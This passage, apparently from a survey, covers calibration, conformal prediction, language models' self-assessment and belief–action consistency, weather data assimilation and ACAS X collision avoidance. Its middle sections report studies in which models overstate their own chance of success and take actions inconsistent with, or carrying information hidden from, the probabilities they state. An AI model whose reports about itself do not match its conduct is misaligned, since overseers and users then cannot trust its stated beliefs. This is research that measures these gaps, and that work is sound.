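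In Lawal and colleagues' familiar cases, the ranges from conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every data set, close to the 95% target. One version gives no range when it has too few similar past cases. On the hardest cases, it gave no range 85% of the time. The ranges it did give stayed near the target, but they contained the true value for only 67% of the few concrete specimens that received one. This version also can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, such as a new type of engine fault that gives the usual readings a different meaning.

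The same change in the world can make one model's uncertainty estimates unreliable and barely affect another's. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight prediction tasks from one supply chain during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests for changed data detected a change in all eight, so they couldn't show which models were failing. The worst failures came from models that depended heavily on a single input, often a transaction number. Such numbers rarely repeat, so a poor choice of inputs may have contributed as much to these failures as the pandemic did.

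The repairs make predictions less informative. Lee found that adjusting the margin after each observed outcome restored the coverage rate by listing many more possible answers. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reports the same trade-off for image recognition.

Theorems can put a bound on how much coverage is lost when the data change, if someone knows how large the change is. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a small language model on school maths problems and tested it on increasingly different questions, including graduate-level science. Coverage always stayed above the theorem's minimum, but that minimum falls as the questions differ more from the calibration problems, so coverage may not have stayed near the 88% target.

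### Language models' answers and forecasts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and on multiple-choice questions these probabilities can be well calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and much less so afterwards. When people ask a model to state its confidence in words, the confidence it states is usually too high.

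A model can also abstain, but many benchmarks count "I don't know" as a wrong answer and so reward guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech criticised this practice in 2025, and OpenAI illustrated it by comparing two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0, o4-mini averages −0.51 points per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini −0.04, both lower than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

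Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

Forecasting real events is a stricter test, because the answers can't be in the training data. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). The best models were already ahead of the public. The gap between the superforecasters and the best model is about the same as the gap between a forecaster who is always 91% sure and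 right 91% of the time, and one who is always 89% sure and right 89% of the time. The institute estimated that models would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026 if the trend continued, with a wide margin of error. These scores predate the leading models of 2026.

Systems built around language models have also entered forecasting tournaments against people. One from Mantic, a British start-up, finished eighth in the summer 2025 cup run by the site Metaculus.

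### Whether models can predict their own success

An agent that decides whether to attempt a task needs to estimate its probability of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for this probability before each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates, on average, to the tasks they went on to solve than to those they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the two, although successive Claude models from Anthropic improved.

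In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. A job paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for a failure. Half the tasks were within the models' ability, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per offer. The models saw the results of the jobs they had accepted. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half and its profits had risen. It had become more selective, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and earned roughly nothing.

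Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions fitted the stated probabilities. A consistent agent accepts offers above some probability $p$ and declines those below it. At exactly $p$ it is indifferent, so if $u(w)$ is its utility for having $w$ dollars,

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

For each model and level of wealth, the threshold that best fitted the model's choices predicted nearly all of them. The utility functions derived from these thresholds always rose with wealth. The models were therefore roughly rational given their estimates, and lost money mainly because those estimates were too high.

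However, this is a weak test of rationality. The instructions were to maximise profit, which calls for a threshold of 50%, but the models behaved as if they disliked risk. With a threshold of 70%, for example, losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as winning one. This caution helped because it offset some of the models' overconfidence. The models also wrote each estimate and decision on the same line, which may have made the two more consistent with each other. The experiment used only tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed, which were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary tasks.

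Models' estimates didn't reliably improve as they progressed through a longer task. In a third experiment, ten models fixed bugs in real software and gave a new probability of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may judge themselves better.

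### Possibilities that no model includes

All these methods can miss a possibility that nobody has represented. A mixture gives it zero probability, the members of an ensemble may agree on the wrong answer, and a conformal margin reflects only past errors. Some designers therefore add a cautious rule.

Worst-case planning chooses the action whose worst expected result, over a set of models, is the least bad. Suppose an alarm has sounded, and the agent knows only that between 2% and 10% of machines are faulty. Repairing the machine costs at most 91.6 on average, while leaving it alone costs up to 333, so the agent repairs it. Repairing costs 7.5 more per alarm than leaving the machine alone if the true rate is 2%, but 267 less if it is 10%.

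The rule's extra cost rises quickly as the set of models grows. An agent that treats every fault probability as possible must repair every machine, because a missed fault costs far more than a repair. At the original rates, it then pays 90 per machine instead of 28 and loses all the savings from the alarm. The rule still doesn't protect against possibilities outside the set, such as repairs that damage the machines.

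Deferring to a person can add information that is in none of the models. Suppose a technician charges 20 to inspect a machine and is always right. The agent should ask for an inspection after an alarm, when its best choice without one would cost 67 on average, but not after silence, when that choice would cost 14. Asking only after alarms lowers the average cost per machine from 28 to about 15.

This arrangement can fail when conditions change. An agent that detects the change may ask about nearly everything, like the conformal method that refused 85% of the hard cases, and there may not be enough people or time to answer. If the agent misses the change, it stays confident and never asks. To catch confident mistakes, the technician would also have to inspect some machines at random, which is slow. If one case in a thousand is a confident mistake and the technician checks a random 1% of all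 cases, the agent will handle 100,000 cases on average before the technician finds the first mistake.

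## Experiments on turning beliefs and costs into choices

An agent with a good probability estimate still has to use it to choose an action. A program can do this with a few multiplications and a comparison, which need no experimental test. A language model that decides in text may get the calculation wrong, or may act on a different probability from the one it states. Researchers tested for these errors in several experiments in 2026 by giving models both evidence and costs.

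### Belief loss and optimisation residual

Sun and colleagues used problems whose true probabilities they knew. Each prompt lists earlier cases with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, then describes a new case. The probability of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present. In one conversation, the model estimates this probability for the new case. In separate conversations, it decides whether to label the case positive under nine pairs of costs for a false alarm and a miss. Each pair adds up to 10, so the probability thresholds for a positive label run from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

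Suppose a false alarm costs 2 and a miss costs 8, so the threshold is 0.2, and the true probability is 0.3. A positive label then costs 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average and a negative one costs 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the negative label has a regret of 1. Sun and colleagues divide this by the largest regret possible under those costs, 8, which gives 0.125. This counts as belief loss if the probability the model stated was below the threshold, and as optimisation residual if it was above. For a threshold $\tau$ and a true probability $p^*$, any wrong label has a normalised regret of

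$$\frac{|p^*-\tau|}{\max(\tau,\,1-\tau)},$$

so a mistake costs little when the probability is near the threshold. Labelling at random would give an average of about 0.22.

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had no regret at any threshold on problems with zero or one feature when they reasoned before answering. Every model had some regret on problems with more features.

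| | Three features: belief loss | Three features: residual | Five features: belief loss | Five features: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
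| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

The models that reasoned lost mostly through their beliefs, while those that answered at once lost mostly at the step from belief to choice.

However, the belief loss of the best models may come from an ambiguity in the task, because the prompt doesn't say that only the number of features matters. Sun and colleagues therefore rescored the same answers using only the earlier cases whose features exactly matched those of the new case. On five-feature problems, the total regret of GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 0.021 to about zero, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.022 to 0.003. These models had apparently relied on exact matches and counted them correctly. Pooling similar cases would give a steadier estimate, since a new case may have only about five exact matches among the 300 listed.

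Sun and colleagues tested the last step separately by giving GPT-5.5 its own stated probabilities without the evidence and asking only for the decision, which required only arithmetic. With reasoning, it always chose the action those probabilities implied. Without reasoning, it did so 87.7% of the time, hardly better than the 87.0% when it had to judge the evidence itself.

Belief loss is also the regret that would remain if a program applied the costs to the model's stated probability. On three-feature problems, this would cut Qwen 3.6's regret from 0.149 to 0.017, and that of GPT-5.5 without reasoning from 0.029 to 0.007. So a designer who has the costs as numbers can avoid most of these models' regret by having a program make the final choice. Doing so would improve little on the choices of the models that reasoned.

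### Training for better beliefs or better decisions

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by trial and error on three tasks, comparing four kinds of reward. The first task used the feature problems, the second asked for hail warnings based on an expert-built weather model, and the third used clinical notes about simulated patients. The table shows how each reward changed the results for hail warnings (negative numbers are improvements).

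| What the training rewarded | Belief loss | Total regret, deciding in a separate conversation | Total regret, deciding with its stated probability in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Each of these in half the examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Accurate probabilities, then decisions that fit them | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

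Rewarding the model for accurate probabilities removed much of the belief loss but hardly improved its separate decisions, so it evidently wasn't using the better probabilities to make them. When Sun and colleagues repeated the training with a small Llama model, its probabilities improved but its decisions about hail got worse.

Rewarding good decisions produced the largest improvement in the table, while the stated probabilities barely changed. The model may have learned a direct rule from evidence and costs to labels, somewhat like the strip of wire that repairs a machine when its alarm sounds. That improvement was much smaller when the model first had to state a probability. (The last two columns start from different levels, though. The untrained model already had lower regret with its probability in view, so it had less room to improve.)

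Mixing the two rewards worked well regardless of how Sun and colleagues asked for the decision. On the clinical notes, the gains also carried over to a version that added deferring as a third option. But every reward used the true probabilities, which a designer knows only for simulated cases.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

The split into belief loss and residual relies on a single stated probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead inferred each model's belief from many answers. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two groups in a survey experiment would have the higher average result.

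Three of the questions are about how likely the event is, and 13 call for a decision. The decisions take different forms but have the same probability threshold. For example, a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 10%, and the threshold is also 10% when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder infer one number $z$ between 0 and 1, the supposed belief. They assume that the probability $q$ of answering yes to a decision question follows

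$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the question but not on the case. With $\alpha = 4.4$ and $\beta = 2$, for example, a model says yes half the time when $z$ is 0.10 and 84% of the time when it is 0.20. A larger $\beta$ makes the switch sharper. If a model's answers had no common source, no single number could predict them all.

Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. For the most capable models, they ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second number per case didn't help. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

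The weaker models' thresholds also changed with the wording: they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about costs. In the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, this difference largely disappeared, and the thresholds were close to the instructed ones. This is better evidence that the model used a probability than the prediction scores alone provide, because any rough sense of how suspicious a case looks would also help predict all 16 answers. Each prompt also asked the model to write out its reasoning first, which probably made a capable model's answers more consistent because it could state a probability and then apply it.

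However, a model's belief about a case depends partly on the reasoning it writes first. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. A probability from one conversation can therefore differ from the one behind a decision in another, even if the model reports both honestly.

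### Information missing from a stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test stated beliefs without assuming anything about the model's costs. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% probability of heart disease, diagnoses the disease in some of them and not in others. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often, its choices contain information that the 30% left out. For a valid belief report, the action $a$ should reveal nothing more about the true state $\theta$ once the stated probability $p$ is known:

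$$a \perp \theta \mid p.$$

Yamin and colleagues also require the model's choices to shift towards actions that suit illness as $p$ rises. They prove that no conditions beyond these two can be tested from outside. If both hold, some nearly rational agent that really believed the stated probabilities would produce the same data.

They applied the tests to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. In all 16 combinations of model setup and task, the models' actions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, though usually not much. Adding the action to the stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one. The direction was unclear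 in the other six.

A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. If its beliefs are 0.30 for one patient and 0.40 for another but it reports 0.35 for both, its choices can still reflect the difference. A model could also pass both tests with false reports if it misreported its beliefs skilfully enough. Wilder co-wrote this study and the two described next, so their agreement with his work with Smolin is not independent confirmation.

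### When the costs change the belief

The cost of missing a fault doesn't affect whether a machine is faulty, so changing that cost should not change the probability an agent assigns to a fault. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that small models often break this rule. They turned rows from 20 public data sets into short descriptions, such as a student with poor grades who may drop out. They asked each model for the probability five times without mentioning any decision, then presented the same description in a new conversation with a choice and its costs, where the model gave both a probability and an action.

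Some difference between the two probabilities is just random variation in the model's answers. If $\sigma_C$ is the spread of probabilities stated with a decision and $\sigma_A$ the spread of those stated without one, the average difference from chance alone is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\tfrac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}.$$

With both spreads at 0.05, this is 0.044. After allowing for chance, the models' probabilities moved by 0.10 to 0.27 on average when costs appeared. The six Gemma and Qwen models had at most 12 billion parameters each.

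A shift of that size matters in the student example, where needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. The threshold for offering support is a dropout probability of 0.091, so a change from 0.05 to 0.15 reverses the decision. Some shifts may not be mistakes, though. Some prompts present the decision as a bet or a trade, and outside an experiment, the odds someone offers can be evidence of how likely the event is.

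The models also chose actions that were wrong given the probability they stated in the same response. When they answered without reasoning, this was true of between a quarter and a half of their actions. When they reasoned first, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for the three best models.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the action it implied. The examples never included the true outcomes, so this training could make a model more consistent but not better informed. Models trained to answer directly made fewer inconsistent choices on every part of the test. Most did nearly as well on new kinds of data as on familiar ones. When the costs were presented in entirely new ways, 16% to 43% of the models' actions were still inconsistent. Training with written-out calculations gave the best results, with fewer than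 2% of actions inconsistent for three models when the costs were presented in familiar ways. When the presentation was entirely new, three models did worse than they had with reasoning but no fine-tuning.

### Costs that nobody stated

In another test, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half the problems and put an irrelevant sentence of the same length in their place, such as one about how long the paperwork takes. The models had to say which costs, if any, were missing, and decide only when both were present. Without reasoning or training, they correctly identified what, if anything, was missing on 11% to 43% of problems. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%.

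Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, but the same models then made inconsistent choices on 12% to 27% of the complete problems. In another arrangement, one model checked for missing costs and passed complete problems to a second model trained only to decide. For five of the six base models, this pair was the most accurate arrangement, getting 88% to 99% of problems right from start to finish.

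The test requires a model to withhold its decision whenever a cost is missing, which is stricter than expected utility requires. Suppose a machine's alarm has sounded, the probability of a fault is 1/3 and a missed fault costs 1,000, but nobody has said what a needless repair costs. Repairing is the better choice if that cost is below 500, so an agent that knows roughly what repairs cost can decide without asking.

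### Adopting a user's costs

A user who does state the costs needs the model to apply those and not its own. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured this on the same four diagnosis tasks with the same four models, which could diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They inferred the costs each model seemed to be using by finding the ones that best explained its choices, assuming that the probability of action $a$ is

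$$\frac{e^{-\bar\ell(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\bar\ell(a')}},$$

where $\bar\ell(a)$ is the action's expected cost under the model's stated probability. Only the ratios between the costs have a clear meaning here.

The models' stated costs for a task predicted their choices poorly, matching 24% to 58% of them, while the inferred costs matched 61% to 82%. The second range is less impressive because some models deferred on nearly every case, which a very low cost for deferring easily explains.

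When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Moving too little can matter a great deal. Suppose a model weighs a missed illness twice as heavily as a false alarm, and a doctor tells it to use a ratio of 32. If the model ends up at 8, it has moved halfway on Yamin and colleagues' scale, which counts doublings. If it can't defer, it then diagnoses illness only when the probability is above 11%, so it misses the patients between 3% and 11% whom the doctor wanted it to diagnose as ill.

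When the models were given the correct probability, they deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although nobody had mentioned costs. The improvement expected from better probabilities alone didn't predict the actual improvement (the correlation was −0.26). Adding the costs inferred afterwards raised the correlation to 0.75, but those costs were inferred from the same decisions whose results they were used to predict. An expected-utility agent can change either its probability or its costs without changing the other, and these models didn't reliably do either.

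### Choices over many steps

Each trial in these experiments is a single decision with two or three options. In a longer task, an agent has to compare what each action leads to several steps later, and small inconsistencies have more chances to matter. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 with reasoning matched its separately stated belief in 98.4% of decisions. If mismatches were independent, it would make 50 decisions without a mismatch 45% of the time at that rate, but only about once in a thousand attempts at the 87% it reached without reasoning. Many mismatches would do no harm, and an agent can often correct one at the next step, so these figures don't predict how often tasks would fail.

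There is less evidence about belief and action in longer tasks. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) studies language models playing games with hidden information, and finds that a model's action can conflict with the belief it states at the moment it acts. The paper also discusses Agent-BRACE, the system described earlier in which one model writes a list of beliefs for another. It notes that the tests of that system measured whether the list helped the agent succeed, but not whether each action fitted the list.

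In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the open model gpt-oss-20b moved through small grids for 3,194 steps. The researchers used some of its moves to try to infer which squares it preferred. The inferred preferences predicted 45% of its other moves when it reasoned first, and 29% of the moves it would have made without reasoning. The method looks only one step ahead, so it could miss the purpose of a detour, but it worked much better on the moves of an optimal planner. In three of the failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

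## Weather forecasting and aircraft collision avoidance in operation

Most of the experiments so far lasted hours or weeks, but weather services and aircraft collision-avoidance systems have been in everyday use for decades. A weather service estimates the current state and predicts what will follow, but leaves the choice of action to its users. A collision-avoidance system also chooses an action, and must do so within about a minute.

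### Estimating the state of the atmosphere

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model called IFS, which divides the atmosphere into about 900 million cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Each forecast has to start from a temperature, wind and humidity for every cell. ECMWF uses tens of millions of observations a day, but they leave large gaps, and most come from satellites, which measure radiation instead of temperature or wind.

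Data assimilation fills the gaps by making a short forecast from the previous estimate and correcting it with new observations, as a Kalman filter does. But an ordinary Kalman filter keeps a table of the error covariances between every pair of variables, which would need about $10^{18}$ entries for temperature alone.

Variational assimilation avoids storing this table. ECMWF has used a version called 4D-Var since 1997. It looks for the starting state $x$ that best fits both the earlier forecast $x_b$ and all the observations $y_k$ from a period of several hours, by minimising

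$$J(x)=\tfrac12(x-x_b)^{\!\top}B^{-1}(x-x_b)+\tfrac12\sum_k\big(y_k-H_k(M_k(x))\big)^{\!\top}R_k^{-1}\big(y_k-H_k(M_k(x))\big).$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the state the model predicts for time $k$, and $H_k$ converts it into what the instruments should read. $B$ and $R_k$ describe the typical errors of the earlier forecast and of the observations, so a mismatch counts for less where errors are usually large. Simplified formulas replace the full table $B$. A companion program works backwards in time from each mismatch to find which changes to the starting state would reduce it. If a humid patch of air turns up further east than predicted, 4D-Var can correct the wind that carried it there, even if no instrument measured the wind.

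### Fifty forecasts

4D-Var produces a single best estimate instead of a belief state. To represent uncertainty, ECMWF repeats the assimilation 50 times with small random changes to the observations and the model, and uses the differences between the results to vary the starting conditions of 50 extra forecasts. With the unaltered forecast, these form an ensemble of 51. If 17 of them predict rain, the probability of rain is about a third.

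As with the opinion polls mentioned earlier, a small sample can be enough. Fifty runs estimate the spread of possible temperatures in one city to within about 10%, however many cells the model has. A sample this small is less useful for rare events. An event with a probability of 1% has a 61% chance of appearing in none of the 50 runs.

Estimating how errors in different places are related is harder. The ensemble Kalman filters described earlier, the main alternative to variational methods, calculate these relationships directly from the runs. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 °C more than the forecast, and the reading and the forecast each have an error variance of 1. The filter raises its estimate there by 1 °C. If forecast errors in a nearby town have a correlation of 0.8 with those at the thermometer, it raises its estimate for the town by 0.8 °C. But in a sample of 50 runs, even two unrelated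 places typically have a correlation of about 0.14 by chance. The filter therefore changes its temperature estimate for the other side of the world by about 0.14 °C, in a random direction.

A thousand readings from unrelated places would also reduce the ensemble's variance at a given location by about 95%, even though none of them contained any information about that location. The filter would then overestimate the accuracy of its estimate there and give almost no weight to a good local observation.

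The remedy is localisation, which multiplies each estimated relationship by a factor that falls from 1 for neighbouring places to 0 beyond a chosen distance. It also lets each region combine the runs differently, whereas without it every correction must be a mixture of the same 49 global patterns. However, localisation also discards real long-distance relationships. In 2014 Takemasa Miyoshi and colleagues ran an ensemble of 10,240 forecasts with a simplified atmosphere model and found genuine correlations over continental distances.

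### Skill by lead time and the limit set by chaos

Forecasters often measure skill by subtracting the seasonal average from the predicted and actual patterns of high and low pressure, then correlating the two. For ECMWF's forecasts of the Northern Hemisphere, this correlation is now roughly 98% three days ahead, a little over 90% at five days, 80% at seven and 50% at ten. By convention, forecasts above 60% count as useful. Peter Bauer and colleagues reported in 2015 that the range of useful forecasts had been growing by about one day per decade.

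ECMWF found further clear improvements after it upgraded IFS in November 2024. Weather near the ground is harder to predict, partly because it depends on processes too small for the model's cells, such as evaporation from leaves. Slides from ECMWF (2026) show night-time temperature errors that recur in the same regions and change with the season. Germany's weather service generally did better on temperature because it keeps adjusting its model's parameters in response to recent errors.

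In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny differences in the starting state of a simple weather-like system grow until two forecasts have nothing in common. If errors always doubled every two days, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by two days, with no fixed limit. But Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones. If errors take four days to spread from weather systems 1,000 km wide to systems twice as wide, and each halving of the size shortens this time by 37%, then observing smaller and smaller features adds 2.5 days, 1.6 days, 1 day and so on to the first four. The total never exceeds about 11 days, after which even a nearly perfect starting estimate gives a useless forecast.

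In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. They also estimated that reducing the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of their size would extend good forecasts by up to five days.

Learned models have made this limit harder to test. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that very small differences between starting states grew more slowly in one of them, Pangu-Weather, than in physical models. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting states of another, GraphCast, and obtained skilful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. They chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which forecasters can't know in advance. The adjustments may also have compensated for errors in the model, so the result doesn't show that real forecasts could reach that far.

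### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside IFS in February 2025 and added a 51-member ensemble in July. AIFS was trained on decades of past atmospheric states to predict the next one. Its grid has cells about 30 km wide and 13 layers, compared with 9 km and 137 layers for IFS. It makes a forecast about ten times faster than IFS and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. A second version of AIFS followed in 2026, together with another upgrade of IFS, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS*.

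To keep the AIFS ensemble from blending possible outcomes, as models that give a single prediction can, ECMWF trained it on a score for whole ensembles, the continuous ranked probability score. For $M$ predictions $x_m$ and an outcome $y$, its basic form is

$$\frac1M\sum_m|x_m-y|-\frac1{2M^2}\sum_{m,n}|x_m-x_n|,$$

where lower is better. Suppose a storm will bring winds of either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal probability. If every member predicts the average, 20, the score is 10. If half predict 10 and half predict 30, it is 5, so the model does better by keeping the two possibilities separate.

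ECMWF reported that AIFS beat the physical model by up to 20% on some measures. But at more than 9,000 weather stations between July and November 2025, the physical ensemble predicted wind near the ground substantially better than AIFS at every lead time. Correcting both systems statistically removed much of the difference, and the physical ensemble then led mainly at short range.

The US weather service introduced learned models in December 2025. One of its new systems combines 31 forecasts from learned models with 31 from physics-based models. The service said this combination usually beat either group alone, presumably because the two kinds of model make different errors.

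Results on extreme weather depend on what the models are predicting. Ho, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of data-driven weather forecast models performance*, found that learned models were generally better than IFS at predicting where and when tropical cyclones would form in the western North Pacific in 2024. But Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that IFS was consistently better at record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to underestimate these extremes, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more.

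Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this more directly by removing all strong cyclones from a model's training data. The model then forecast weaker storms in place of the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still predict some of them there, because its training data included similar storms elsewhere. Learned models can therefore predict a familiar kind of event in a new place, but they are less reliable when the kind of event is new. A physical model also makes errors in such conditions, but its equations for the movement of air still apply.

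### Doing without the conventional estimate

AIFS still depends on the physical model. It is trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with 4D-Var and an earlier version of IFS. Its daily forecasts start from the current 4D-Var estimate. Since AIFS and IFS start from nearly the same state estimate, comparisons between them mostly test the outcome model.

Several groups are also trying to replace the state estimate. In 2025, Anna Allen and colleagues published Aardvark Weather, which turns observations into forecasts without using a physical model when it runs, though its training still used ERA5. It beat the main US physical model on many measures with about a tenth of the observations. ECMWF's AI-DOP learns to predict future observations from past ones. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, describe it as a rapidly evolving line of research that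 has produced medium-range forecasts, but ECMWF has not replaced 4D-Var with it.

### From rules to expected costs

Large airliners worldwide must carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and applies a long list of rules. When it compares possible manoeuvres, it assumes that the pilot will respond after exactly five seconds. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of its TCAS advisory to climb. The other crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend, and TCAS never reversed that advisory.

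ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), replaces most of these rules with expected costs. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, set out an early version. (The colleagues included Leslie Kaelbling, whose POMDP work the opening section described.)

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker that applies methods such as Kalman filters to each source of data, which may include transponder replies, radar and the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The tracker chooses the best source for each aircraft and produces a belief state, a small set of possible positions and speeds, each with a weight.

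ACAS Xa, the version that would replace TCAS, uses an outcome model with only five variables: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft are too close horizontally. In the model, the other aircraft speeds up or slows down at random, and the pilot takes a random time to respond. A near collision, defined as coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, carries a very large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one.

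The designers calculate the costs in advance by dynamic programming, the backward planning described earlier. If $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advisory $a$ in state $s$, the table contains

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

In a toy version, the penalty is 1,000 for being level with the other aircraft when time runs out and 10 for each step with an advisory. An advisory to climb or descend moves the aircraft one level in that direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise has no effect. Without an advisory, the aircraft moves up one level with probability 0.25, moves down one level with probability 0.25, and otherwise stays where it is.

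| Position relative to the other aircraft | Best choice and cost, one step left | Best choice and cost, two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Climb or descend, 210 | Climb or descend, 60 |
| One level above | Climb, 10 | Climb, 12 |
| Two levels above | No advisory, 0 | No advisory, 2.5 |

With one step left, a level aircraft that climbs has a 0.2 chance of collision, so the expected cost is 200 for the collision risk plus 10 for the advisory, or 210. With two steps left, the expected cost is 10 for the advisory plus the costs in the first column weighted by their probabilities, which gives 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 210 = 60.

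The real problem has up to ten million states. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that an ordinary desktop computer could fill in the table in about ten minutes, and that the table took up 300 MB. The calculation covers more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, without listing each path. It also produced advice that surprised people with long experience of TCAS. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, waiting can be the best choice, because random movement may soon make one direction clearly safer.

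### Averaging over an uncertain state

The table assumes that the system knows the state. During a flight, ACAS X looks up the cost of each advisory in every state in its belief $b$, takes the weighted average, and chooses the lowest:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

This method, called QMDP, needs very little computation. Its weakness is that the values in the table are calculated as if all uncertainty about the state will disappear after the next step.

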